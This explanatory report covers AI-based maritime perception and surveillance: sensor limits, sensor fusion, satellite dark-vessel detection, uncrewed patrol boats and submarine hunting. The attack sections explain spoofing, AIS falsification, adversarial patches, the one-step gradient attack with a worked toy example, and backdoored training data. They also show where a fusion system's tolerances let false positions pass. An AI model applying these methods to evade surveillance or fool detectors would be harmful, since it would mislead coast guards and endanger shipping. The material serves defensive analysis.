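# Security challenges of AI in maritime sensing and marine perception

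## What do machines use to see at sea, and how can they be attacked?

Maritime perception means working out which vessels are on or under the water around a ship or off a coast, what kind each one is and where it is going. Since the 1940s, watchkeepers have done this by eye and with radar. Coast guards, navies and shipping companies now give part of the work to software, which detects vessels from radio reports, radar echoes, images and underwater sound and plots them on a single chart. Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), which a remote operator or a program steers, depend on this software most because nobody is on board to check by eye. Anyone who wants to go unnoticed or be mistaken for someone else has a reason to deceive it. How easily they can do so depends largely on what each input measures and what it leaves out.

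### The inputs and their limits

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio system that ships use to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course. The messages carry no authentication, so a receiver cannot verify that the sender is the ship it names. Because AIS depends on what ships report about themselves, it misses ships that do not transmit and can show false information about those that do. The UN's telecommunications agency set reporting intervals in a technical standard (ITU, 2006), which it has since revised. Under the 2006 version, a ship reports every two seconds above 23 knots, every ten seconds below 14 knots on a steady course, and every three minutes at anchor. The U.S. Coast Guard's *How AIS Works* puts the typical range at sea at 20 nautical miles (37 km) and notes that the signal can reach around bends and behind low islands. Satellites also pick up the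 signal, but with less frequent updates.

Satellite navigation (GNSS, the family that includes GPS and Galileo) gives a ship its own position but no information about other vessels. A small consumer GPS logger is accurate to about 3 to 5 metres, according to *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which used one aboard a ship as a reference. GNSS matters to perception because AIS normally takes both its position and its timing from a GNSS receiver. A false satellite signal therefore shifts the ship on its own chart and in every AIS report it broadcasts. This happens in practice, and *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) measures it across global ship traffic.

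Radar needs no cooperation from the other vessel. An antenna sends out microwave pulses, and the delay and direction of the echo give range and bearing. The horizon sets the outer limit. A manufacturer's manual, *Radar Observation*, gives the rule for normal weather:

R = 2.2 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here R is the range in nautical miles, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and target in metres. An antenna at 9 metres and a target 16 metres high give a range of 15.4 nautical miles. A coastal station with its antenna at 100 metres would reach the top of a ship 10 metres high at about 29 nautical miles.

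Radar stops detecting small boats well before the horizon because they return so little energy. Under IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004), the minimum that the UN's shipping agency recommends for shipborne radar, a set should detect a large ship at 11 nautical miles but a 10-metre boat without a radar reflector at only 3.4. That boat is 2 metres high, so with the standard's 15-metre antenna, the horizon rule would allow detection at 11.6 nautical miles. The standard's detection ranges assume a calm sea and no rain. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) notes that wood and other non-metallic materials make detection even harder.

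A radar echo doesn't identify an object and shows very little of its shape. The IMO standard requires a radar to separate two objects at equal range if they are 2.5 degrees apart, which is about 80 metres at one nautical mile. At that range, two boats running side by side about 40 metres apart may well appear as one.

Cameras supply the detail that radar lacks, and at close range they are the main way to identify a vessel's type. They are less useful at long range because distant objects fill few pixels. The camera in NavEYE, the shipboard system that Liu and colleagues built, has a 62.8-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide. The width in pixels of an object near the centre of the image is therefore roughly 1,570 times its length divided by its distance. A 200-metre ship seen side-on at five nautical miles spans about 34 pixels. A 10-metre boat spans eight or nine pixels at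 one nautical mile, and between two and three at 3.4 nautical miles, where a radar should detect it. A single camera also cannot measure distance directly.

Thermal infrared cameras record emitted heat, so they work at night. They usually have fewer pixels than visible-light cameras. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives 640 by 512 as a typical resolution. Heavy rain or a warm background can also hide the target. Some USVs also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but it is mostly useful for berthing and detecting close obstacles.

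Satellites cover whole seas at once. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an imaging radar on satellites or aircraft, works at night and through cloud. Optical satellite images are easier to interpret, but cloud blocks the view. *Multi-Modal Perception and Fusion for Maritime Autonomy* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2025) puts the gap between satellite passes at several hours to days, and adds that freely available images are often too coarse for small craft. Satellite images are most useful when compared with AIS reports. A ship that appears in an image but matches no AIS report is called a *dark vessel*.

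Machines rely on sonar under water because light fades quickly there and sound carries. Sonar has a range of up to several kilometres, according to the same survey, and finds submerged objects that the other sensors on this list cannot. Its images are coarse and noisy, and like radar, it returns echoes that don't identify the object.

### From raw signal to operator's screen

The *Zhoudou 16*, a 62-metre roll-on/roll-off ship, was the reference vessel in the NavEYE trials near Zhoushan, China, and serves as an example here. It appears at about the same time as an AIS message with its name and position, a radar echo, and a patch of pixels in a video frame.

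The pixels go to a *detector*, a trained model that finds objects and gives each one a box, a class ("ship", "buoy") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software discards everything that scores below a chosen *detection threshold*, and the operator sees only the rest. Suppose the detector gives the ferry 0.82, a distant skiff 0.41 and a breaking wave 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 removes both the skiff and the wave, while one of 0.3 keeps both. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces missed boats but increases false alarms, and no setting is perfect. To hide a boat, an attacker only needs to lower its score to just below the threshold.

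A detector's score depends heavily on its training images. Liu and colleagues ran a small general-purpose detector on their footage and measured its mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the ships with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Trained on everyday photographs, the model scored 58.4%. Further training on ship images raised this to 91.0%, and a version that used full-resolution frames, which preserve more of the pixels in small boats, reached 94.0%. On a stricter measure of how tightly the boxes fit, that version scored 63.0%.

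A *tracker* links radar echoes from successive antenna sweeps into a path with a speed and a course. The IMO standard calls for a first indication of a target's motion trend within one minute and a prediction of its motion within three. It also requires the radar to keep tracking the target as long as its echo is clearly visible in five out of ten sweeps.

Next comes *sensor fusion*, the combining of several sensors' evidence into one picture. The hard part is deciding which AIS report belongs to which echo. NavEYE takes the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, divides each by the spread it expects, and combines them:

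D = √[(Δlat/0.005)² + (Δlon/0.005)² + (Δspeed/3)² + (Δcourse/3)²]

Pairs with D above 3 are excluded, and a standard optimisation procedure picks the one-to-one matching with the lowest total D from the rest. If speed and course agree, an AIS position 0.015 degrees (about 1.7 kilometres) north of the radar echo still passes. There are good reasons for this tolerance, since radar is imprecise and AIS reports arrive late, but it also allows a modestly falsified position to pass.

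Even without falsified AIS data, about one in six of the AIS–radar matches in the trials was wrong. The system successfully attached the camera's bounding boxes to the matched tracks in 96.5% of cases in open water and 74.9% in narrow channels, where ships line up behind one another. For each AIS–radar match, it averages the two positions, giving AIS more weight as distance grows because radar error grows with distance and GNSS error does not. This weighting is sensible when ships report their positions truthfully, but it means the system relies most on AIS, which is unauthenticated, at long range, where the camera image has the fewest pixels for checking the reported position.

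The last step is displaying the contact on screen. Under the IMO standard, the display shows the AIS symbol and data by default when an AIS report and a radar track match. If the two later diverge, the display splits them into two targets, but "no alarm should be raised." The watchkeeper therefore has to notice the discrepancy, which might reveal a false position.

### Why the sea is hard without an enemy

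Distance alone makes most targets tiny, as the pixel figures show. Weather then takes away contrast. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of restricted visibility, describe haze with a simple formula in which the camera records

g = f·t + A·(1 − t)

where f is the true brightness, A the brightness of the haze and t the share of light that gets through. Take a dark hull at 0.2 against water at 0.6, with A at 0.8. If a quarter of the light gets through, the camera records 0.65 and 0.75. A difference of 0.4 has shrunk to 0.1, and the few pixels that made up the boat now barely stand out. Glare, reflections and spray on the lens do their own damage, and the camera pitches and rolls with the ship.

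Radar works better in fog, but waves and rain also return echoes. This *clutter* can hide a small boat's echo, and filters that suppress clutter can suppress that echo too. The IMO standard allows for this by setting no minimum range for bad weather. It only requires manufacturers to state in the manual how much performance drops in light and heavy rain and in two sea states. Echoes that bounce off a second surface on the way back also confuse the radar picture.

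The sea also has few fixed points to navigate by. A car that loses its satellite position still has kerbs, lane markings and buildings around it, but a boat offshore is surrounded by water. There are more fixed points near land, and *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) uses the shape of the shore as a reference.

All of this makes an attack harder to notice. Wright (2024) observes in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* that a ship's built-in tests check for outright failure and tend to miss a sensor that still works but performs worse. A watchkeeper who sees a blurred infrared image will suspect rain before sabotage, and rain will usually be the cause.

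### Where attacks enter

It helps to sort attacks by where false information enters the system, because a defence at one point may not stop an attack at another.

An attacker can target the *signal*. *Spoofing* means supplying a sensor or receiver with false signals that it accepts as real, such as counterfeit satellite-navigation signals or false radar echoes. *Jamming* means drowning a signal in stronger noise so that the receiver loses it. With AIS, a ship can also falsify the reports it sends, which is called *self-spoofing*. An attack on one sensor can disrupt the output of another. In one of Wright's shipboard experiments, electromagnetic interference aimed at the heading sensor made the radar picture jitter and swing wildly, because a radar display needs the ship's heading to orient its picture relative to north.

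Other attacks change an object's appearance without falsifying any signal. An *adversarial patch* is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to one area, that makes a detector miss or misclassify an object. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) applies the idea to ships. Camouflage and disguise are much older. A USV with the outline of a fishing boat doesn't rely on a quirk of a neural network and may fool people equally well; *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) deals with that case. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, draws the same distinction between objects designed specifically against the model and ordinary objects placed to mislead it. Retraining the model may help more against a patch than against a good disguise, which really does look like something harmless.

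The remaining entry point is the *training data*. In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with this data so that the finished model makes the errors they want. A *backdoor* is a worse form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in the input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that the attacker must both plant the pattern in the training set and later show it to the model. At sea, showing the pattern could be as simple as painting it on a hull, but planting it in the training set is harder.

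Breaking into a ship's computer networks is a large subject, but it concerns perception only when the intruder changes what the sensors report. Wright's example is Stuxnet, a computer virus that made the readings from centrifuges look normal while the machines were breaking down. A similar attack on a ship would leave the radar and the detector working properly but give them, or the operator, false data.

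### What attackers want and what they know

An attacker at sea may want to hide a real contact, disguise it as something else, or invent one that does not exist. Each can be done in more than one way. A smuggler can hide by switching off AIS, by jamming, or perhaps with an adversarial patch, and an attacker can invent a warship with a string of false AIS messages or a false echo. Jamming differs somewhat from the other methods because the operator usually knows that the picture has been lost.

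The other thing that separates attackers is how much they know about the model. NIST distinguishes three levels:

- In a *white-box* attack the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's internal structure. This is rarely realistic, and researchers study it mainly to find the worst case.
- In a *grey-box* attack the attacker knows part of this, for instance the type of network but not its learned values.
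- In a *black-box* attack the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and look at the answers.

Black-box attacks on image classifiers often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A navy is unlikely to let an outsider query its model that many times, so transfer attacks are probably the greater worry for maritime systems. The attacker trains a substitute model, builds the attack against it, and relies on the tendency of different models to fail on the same inputs. Keeping the real model secret offers limited protection, because developers often start from public components. NavEYE's detector, for example, is a published general-purpose network with further training on ship images. An attacker who guessed this would have partial knowledge of the model, making the attack grey-box.

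### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the classic case the change is too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's learned values. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. The formula uses only the gradient's sign, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. The attacker changes only the image, and leaves θ as the developer set it in training to reduce the loss.

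A toy detector shows why such small changes add up. It takes a 100-by-100 grey image, with 10,000 pixels of brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, and sums the results. A total above zero means "ship". Suppose a picture of a patrol boat scores +1, which the logistic function converts to a confidence of 73%. An attacker then darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, a change of under three steps on the usual 255-step scale. Each pixel lowers the total by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, to −1. The confidence falls to 27%, so a detector with a 50% threshold misses the boat.

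Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the total by only about 0.02, a hundred times less, because its changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. A detector that copes well with grain and drizzle may therefore still fail against an attacker. Patches work by the same arithmetic. An attacker who cannot alter the whole image can change a small part of it a lot, and moving 200 pixels by 0.5 each in the right direction also lowers the total by 2.

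The recipe also works on real networks, which are not simple sums. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel in images of handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range. People could still read the digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a high confidence score is not evidence that an input is unaltered.

Why the attack works is less settled, though its success does not depend on the explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave too linearly, like the toy detector. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the path from an original image to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces, which contradicts the explanation as first stated.

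An attack that works on an image file is harder to carry out at sea. The one-step formula assumes that the attacker can change every pixel, but a pattern painted on a ship can't change the pixels that show sea and sky. A painted or printed pattern also has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, and after any changes the camera makes to the image. NIST adds that object detectors are harder to fool than image classifiers, because they examine many overlapping boxes at different scales and the attack has to succeed in all of them. In NavEYE's camera, the whole hull of a 10-metre boat a nautical mile away comes to eight or nine pixels. Hardly any pattern would survive at that size, and an unaided detector might miss the boat anyway.

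## What are navies and coast guards expected to gain from AI surveillance?

Navies and coast guards have far too few ships and crews to watch all the sea they are responsible for. They hope that AI will search satellite images, find ships that do not broadcast their position, pick out suspicious tracks and guard undersea cables. They also want it to run long patrols without a crew, sort sonar recordings and reduce watchkeepers' workload. The evidence for these benefits is very uneven. There are published error rates for satellite search, and records of hours at sea and some accidents for uncrewed patrols. The benefits of using AI to sort sonar recordings are still mostly unproven.

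### Searching satellite images

The best measurements come from *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024), which mapped ships and offshore structures in coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. It used 753,030 SAR images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, covering just over 15% of the ocean, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. Software picked out about 62 million candidate objects. A person checking one every second would need about 17,200 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A trained analyst may well judge a single image better than the software, but no navy has enough analysts to check every image.

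The software's detection rate depends mostly on ship size. It found more than 95% of vessels over 50 metres long and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. Below 25 metres the rate fell steeply, and most boats under 15 metres went undetected. Ships less than a kilometre apart were also harder to detect. No more than about 2% of detections were false. The software therefore works well for finding trawlers and tankers but poorly for finding smugglers' speedboats.

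The other limit on satellite search is time. Two Sentinel-1 satellites together pass over most coasts about every six days. Even if an image reaches a coast guard three hours after it was taken, a ship travelling at 12 knots could be anywhere within 36 nautical miles of where it was seen, an area of about 4,000 square nautical miles. Satellite search is therefore more useful for deciding where to patrol than for catching a particular ship.

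### How dark-vessel detection works

Finding dark vessels involves detecting the ships in a satellite image, working out where each AIS-equipped ship was when the image was taken, matching the two, and listing the detected ships that have no match.

Detection relies on brightness. Open water reflects little radar energy back to the satellite and a metal ship reflects a lot. Paolo and colleagues flagged a pixel when

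x > μ + n·σ

Here x is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness of the water around it, and n is a number the researchers chose. For one of the satellites in 2020 and 2021, n was 22. Suppose calm water has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is then 54, and the software detects a boat with a brightness of 80. In a rougher sea with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold rises to 103 and the software misses the same boat.

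This formula is standard in radar work and involves no AI. A neural network then examines a small cut-out around each bright spot, classifies it as a real object or not, and estimates the object's length. On test images, the classification was right 97.5% of the time. The length estimates were typically off by 22 metres, which is longer than many fishing boats.

The next step is to project the AIS tracks to the moment of the image. A ship at 12 knots covers 370 metres a minute, so ten minutes after its last report it is 3.7 kilometres further on if it held its course. Because ships can change course, the researchers used a year of global AIS data, about 10 billion positions, to work out where ships of a given class and speed tend to be after a given number of minutes. For each ship, they combined a forecast from the last report before the image with a backward estimate from the first report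 after it to map where the ship probably was. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, had developed this method to study fishing on the open ocean.

Each possible pairing of an AIS track and a radar detection then gets a score:

score = p × L_detect × L_match

The first factor, p, is the probability that the ship was at the position of the detection. L_detect is the chance that the satellite would have picked up a ship of that size there, and L_match measures how well the ship's reported length agrees with the length in the image. In an invented example, a 180-metre cargo ship has two bright spots near its track. One looks 170 metres long and has a p of 0.02. The other looks only 30 metres long but is slightly better placed, with a p of 0.03. If L_detect is 0.95 for both, and L_match is 0.2 for the long object and 0.001 for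 the short one, multiplying the three factors gives scores of 0.0038 and about 0.00003. The long object scores much higher despite its worse position. The software assigns the best available match, removes that pair and repeats.

A detection with no match can be a dark vessel only if it is a ship. Paolo and colleagues therefore removed oil platforms, wind turbines, areas of sea ice and everything within a kilometre of the shore. They also had to remove road traffic, because SAR misplaces moving objects and a car on a coastal highway can appear in the water more than a kilometre from the road. Excluding the places where this could happen removed about 1% of all detections.

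The length of the final list depends on the lowest score that counts as a match. If this cut-off is too high, the method lists ships that are broadcasting AIS as dark vessels, and if it is too low, it matches dark vessels to other ships' AIS signals. The researchers had no complete list of correct matches to set the cut-off by, so they estimated that the satellites should have picked up about 17 million AIS-equipped ships in all and chose the cut-off that produced that many matches. This should get the total about right but leave some individual matches wrong. Those errors are acceptable for a world map, but they matter more to a coast guard that is about to send a patrol ship after a particular vessel.

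### What the satellites found

On average, the mapped waters held about 63,300 detectable vessels at any moment, and roughly 30,000 of them matched no AIS track. The untracked share was 72–76% among industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% among other vessels, mainly transport and energy ships. These ranges reflect different assumptions about how many of the vessels were fishing boats and don't include other errors. Many industrial fishing boats are between 10 and 20 metres long, and the method misses many vessels of that size, so the true number of untracked boats is probably higher.

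The study used a neural network to separate fishing boats from other ships based on each vessel's estimated length and maps of the surrounding area, such as water depth, distance from port, sea temperature and usual traffic. The network did not use images of the vessels. It was right about 90% of the time on test cases. This method matters for military use because a naval vessel of the right length in a fishing ground would probably be classified as a fishing boat too, whatever it was doing there.

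A vessel can also be dark without trying to hide. Many boats are not legally required to carry AIS. Satellites receive the signal poorly in some waters, and some governments restrict the data from receivers on shore. Most of Asia's untracked transport and energy ships were in areas of poor satellite reception, so many of them may have been broadcasting normally. Fisheries authorities often run separate, closed tracking systems, which may show boats that are missing from public data.

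Even so, the map showed fishing that AIS alone could not. Earlier research had found much illicit fishing in North Korea's eastern waters, but Paolo and colleagues found that most of the undisclosed fishing was on the western side of the Korean Peninsula. From 2017 to 2019, that area had the densest concentration of fishing vessels in the world, at about 40 per 1,000 square kilometres. Fishing there peaked each May, when China closes its own waters to fishing, and fell by 85% when North Korea shut its borders during the pandemic. A coast guard can use patterns like these to plan patrols, even if the images are days old.

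Sentinel-1 rarely images the open ocean, so the map covers little of it. Kroodsma and colleagues studied two open-ocean areas between September 2019 and January 2020. They estimated that vessels without AIS did about 35% of the longline fishing north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

Newer work has improved the models but has not fully removed these limits. *AI in maritime security* (2025), a review of deep-learning models from 2020 to 2025, attributes more accurate detection to combining satellite images, AIS and radar. It still lists small or partly hidden objects, cluttered scenes, rough seas and unusual vessel behaviour as open problems. More satellites should help with the gaps in time and coverage. Paolo and colleagues expected improvements from two further Sentinel-1 satellites and a NASA radar mission, NISAR, all of which have since reached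 orbit.

### Unusual tracks and undersea cables

A ship that broadcasts its position can still behave suspiciously, for example by slowing down over a cable, circling for hours or leaving the normal route for no clear reason. Software can compare every track in a region with past traffic and flag the unusual ones, which would be hard for a watchkeeper with hundreds of ships on the screen.

The best-known example is Nordic Warden, an operation of the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a British-led group of ten northern European countries. It began on 3 June 2024 as an activity of about four weeks. In the first week, members sent ships and aircraft to monitor vessels whose past or present behaviour warranted a closer look, according to the JEF's *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024). The JEF activated it again around the turn of 2025, after damage to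 Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The British government announced this in *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, and named Russia's "shadow fleet", tankers that carry Russian oil under obscure ownership, as a second target. The JEF, quoted in The Stack's *UK leads new force tracking Russian shadow fleet with AI*, says the system uses AIS and other data to calculate the risk that each vessel poses as it enters an area of interest.

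This is a working system, but its value is hard to judge from outside. If no cable breaks while it is running, it may have deterred someone, or nobody may have been planning anything. A fair test would require knowing how many ships it flagged, how many of those flags were justified, and how many dangerous ships it missed.

Even a low false-alarm rate (the share of harmless ships that the system flags) can make most alerts false when few ships are hostile. Suppose 2,000 ships cross an area in a week and two of them intend harm. A system that catches 90% of hostile ships and flags 2% of harmless ones will produce about 42 alerts, of which 40 are false. The system may still be useful, since 42 ships are far easier to check than 2,000. But someone has to check them, and an alert on its own is weak evidence against any ship. The risk score also relies partly on AIS data, which a ship can falsify.

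### Long patrols without a crew

Uncrewed surface vessels have no crew who need food or rest, so in principle they can stay at sea longer and go where a navy would hesitate to send people. The US Navy has tried them longest in the Middle East, where it set up Task Force 59 in 2021. AI searches the sensor data from the task force's boats and aircraft for patterns of behaviour, then passes the results to commanders and crewed ships. ABC7 San Francisco's *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026) cites Navy officials who say the region has too few crewed ships to keep a constant watch for smuggling and Iranian activity. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the fleet there in 2022, said that uncrewed platforms could keep this watch "for pennies on the dollar" and free crewed ships for other work.

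Eckstein (2022), in *Navy boosting USV presence, network capability in Middle East*, reported that the Navy would have 20 uncrewed boats in the region and expected its partners to add 80. It is unclear whether a connected network of 100 boats ever existed, but Correll (2023), in *Navy ‘tracks’ Iranian ships with unmanned systems in Strait of Hormuz*, reported that the Navy had used the boats to track Iranian vessels.

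The boats then faced a much harder test in the 2026 war with Iran. *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) quotes a Central Command spokesman as saying that by late March the GARC, a speedboat about five metres long, had logged over 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol. That is an average of just under five knots, and about 19 days at sea for a single boat. These figures are a useful measure of reliability, but they don't show what the boats detected or missed. A GARC had earlier collided with another boat at speed during a military test, and one broke down in a failed test in the Middle East shortly before the article was published.

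In June a different model of uncrewed boat, the Corsair, found the two crew members of a US Army helicopter that had gone down off Oman. They climbed aboard, and the boat carried them to where a helicopter could pick them up. The rescue took about two hours. It is probably the clearest public example of an uncrewed boat finding something that mattered, though it isn't clear how much of the search was done by the boat's software and how much by a remote operator. One market researcher puts the Corsair's price at about $1.2 million.

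A month later, three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran, as Barrett reported in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026). Oliverio (2026), in *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems*, describes this as part of a rapid move from exercises into war. An armed boat that mistakes one ship for another could hit the wrong target, a more serious error than the bad report a surveillance boat would produce. When a medium-sized USV deployed for the first time in October 2026, Seck (2026) noted in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that key questions remained about how the Navy would use its larger boats.

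In a broader trial in the Baltic, NATO's Task Force X fielded more than 70 air, surface and underwater systems over three weeks in June 2025 to patrol, watch narrow passages and guard cables. Saildrone's *Baltic Sea Demonstration Shows Capabilities for NATO Task Force X Baltic* (2025) describes the company's contribution of four wind- and solar-powered boats in the Gulf of Finland and the western Baltic. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Task Force X-Baltic* (2026), the systems tracked hundreds of vessels a day in varied weather, and the uncrewed vessels cost one-third as much as comparable coverage with frigates.

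These results are encouraging but should be read with caution. NATO reports average availability of 75% for eight hours a day. If that means each system worked for three-quarters of an eight-hour day, it was on watch for six hours in 24, and watching one spot around the clock would take four systems in rotation. The cost comparison covers only surveillance, but a frigate can also stop and board a suspicious ship. Tracking hundreds of vessels is also a fairly easy test in the Baltic, where most larger ships broadcast AIS. The share of ships without AIS that the systems found would be more informative.

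NATO's members evidently thought the trial worthwhile. In February 2026, eight of them signed a letter of intent for a second phase, in which countries own the systems and NATO can task them. Germany has bought uncrewed systems for reconnaissance, underwater sensing and mine clearance, and Britain and the United States have awarded contracts to companies that took part.

### Sonar recordings and the human watch

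Underwater sensors record more sound than people can listen to. A hundred hydrophones (underwater microphones) record 2,400 hours a day, enough to occupy 300 listeners on eight-hour shifts. Most of it is waves, rain, animals and ordinary shipping. Software that discards the obvious cases would leave human analysts with the few minutes worth hearing. It doesn't need to match a good sonar operator to be useful, but it must keep the faint and unfamiliar sounds, which are the ones an enemy submarine is most likely to make. Navies rarely publish how well their sonar software does this, and outside researchers have few recordings to test with.

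Navies and coast guards also hope AI will relieve human watchkeepers, but the public evidence for this is equally thin. Ocean News & Technology's *All Eyes on the Water*, a trade article that favours one supplier's camera software, says an Australian patrol-boat trial reduced crew workload but gives no figures. There is better evidence that one person can oversee several boats. The US Navy's *Task Force 59 Launches New Unmanned Task Group 59.1* credits one lieutenant with over 60,000 hours of uncrewed operation at sea. That is almost seven years of continuous operation, so the total must include many boats running at once.

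Operators who spend fewer hours watching screens don't always have less work. If a system raises 40 false alarms a week, they have to investigate all 40, and people who rarely see a real threat may start to dismiss the alerts. Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development*, argue that AI should add to the analytical capacity of naval engineers, not replace their expertise. The same approach seems sensible for watchkeepers, but staff numbers may then fall by less than the time spent watching screens.

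### Will submarines become easy to find?

Hopes for AI surveillance are highest in submarine detection, which is also where physics constrains it most. Britain has tied much of its naval planning to using AI to find submarines. Its Atlantic Bastion programme, which the government set out in *UK unveils new undersea warfare technology to counter threat from Russia*, is meant to combine autonomous vessels and AI with warships and aircraft to protect cables and find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic.

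The programme has moved from announcement to contract in about a year. At its launch in December 2025, the Royal Navy reported £14 million in combined government and industry funding for testing and development, and promised equipment in the water in 2026. In February 2026, the minister Al Carns told Parliament that the scope still depended on a pending investment plan (Parallel Parliament, *Navy*, 2026). Janes reported that the plan, published on 30 June, committed the Navy to a mix of crewed and uncrewed vessels.

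The Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026), published on 10 November, announced funding for Atlantic Net, a surveillance service developed with the company Ocean Infinity Solutions. Five days later, *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months* (Allison, 2026) reported that the head of the Navy expected the service to be operational within months. Until then, its ability to find submarines is unproven. NATO has a related plan to link frigates, underwater drones and satellites in one network, which *Britain leads biggest NATO undersea effort since Cold War* (Allison, 2026) describes as the alliance's largest undersea effort since the Cold War.

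Optimists argue that AI surveillance will make submarines easier to find. Navies used to hunt them with a few expensive ships and aircraft, which a submarine could avoid. Cheap sensors can be spread so widely that a submarine has to pass close to some of them. Each sensor may pick up only a faint trace, but software can compare traces across the network and recognise a pattern that no single operator would notice. In a September 2026 trial of this idea, six British robotic sailboats with hydrophones formed a picket line to detect and track underwater targets, as Allison reported in *British robot sailboats test submarine picket line* (2026).

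The sceptical argument begins with how little of a submarine's noise reaches a sensor. A standard rule, the passive sonar equation, gives the condition for hearing it:

SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

All the terms are in decibels, where 10 decibels is a tenfold change in power. SL is the noise the submarine makes, TL is the loss on the way to the sensor, and NL is the background noise of the sea. AG is the gain from combining several hydrophones, and DT is how far the signal must stand out before the system can detect it. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, TL is 20·log₁₀(r), where r is the distance in metres.

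Round numbers, not taken from any real submarine, illustrate this. With SL at 130, NL at 60, AG at 10 and DT at 0, a sensor can detect the submarine after a loss of up to 80 decibels, which gives a range of 10 kilometres. A line of sensors across a 1,000-kilometre gap would need 50 of them, and covering a million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 3,200, even with no overlap. If the submarine were 10 decibels quieter, the range would shrink to 3.2 kilometres, and the line would need about 160 sensors and the open ocean about 32,000.

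In this equation, AI mainly lowers DT, by recognising weaker signals. If better software lowered DT by 5 decibels, the range against the quieter submarine would rise from 3.2 to 5.6 kilometres, but this would make up for only half of the 10 decibels. Software also can't recover sound that never reaches the sensor. Layers of warmer and colder water bend sound away from some depths, creating zones where a nearby submarine is very hard to hear. Storms and busy shipping raise the background noise, so a range that holds on a calm day may not hold the next day.

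Satellites can't easily solve this problem, because radar waves penetrate only the top few centimetres of seawater at most. The SAR methods that find fishing fleets therefore can't detect a submerged hull. They could only detect a disturbance at the surface, which is faint for a deep, slow submarine and easily lost among waves. Seawater also absorbs radio waves, so an underwater sensor has to send its data by cable, come up to the surface to transmit, or use sound, which carries far less information.

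Large networks can reduce false alarms by requiring two neighbouring sensors to agree. If 50 sensors each make a decision once a minute and are wrong once in 10,000 times, they produce about seven false alarms a day. The agreement rule would remove nearly all of these if the errors were independent, but they often aren't, because a passing trawler can trigger both sensors at once. Telling a trawler from a submarine is a recognition problem, and good software could help a great deal with it.

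Hearing a submarine once is also much easier than following it. A picket line can detect that something has crossed, but the submarine then moves into water with fewer sensors. *The Atlantic Bastion*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends larger uncrewed vessels with active sonar to keep track of submarines beyond the line. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so quiet machinery doesn't protect a submarine from it. But the sound has to travel both ways, so doubling the range weakens the signal by 12 decibels, compared with 6 for passive listening. Every pulse also reveals the sender's position.

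The sceptics seem right about the open ocean, but the optimists may be right about narrow passages, because a few hundred sensors across a gap are affordable and tens of thousands across an ocean are not. The official aims fit this reading. Captain James Lovell of the Royal Navy, quoted in the UK Defence Journal's *More detail emerges on Royal Navy Atlantic Bastion*, described the new sensors as a complement to existing forces. Bahtic (2026), in *Royal Navy gets £90M funding injection for drones, sensors and AI*, writes that Atlantic Net is to give warships and submarines earlier warning and a clearer picture of underwater activity. That would help a frigate captain decide where to search, but it is a much smaller claim than saying that submarines can no longer hide in the ocean.

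## How are ships' positions and identities faked?

Much of the AI surveillance described so far uses AIS as its reference for finding dark vessels and scoring ships near undersea cables. False positions can enter this data in three ways. An outside transmitter can mislead the satellite-navigation receivers of many ships at once, a ship can falsify its own reports, or a third party can inject reports of a ship that isn't there. All three can look the same on a tracking map, but only the first can also mislead crews about their own ship's position.

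### How a false position reaches the screen

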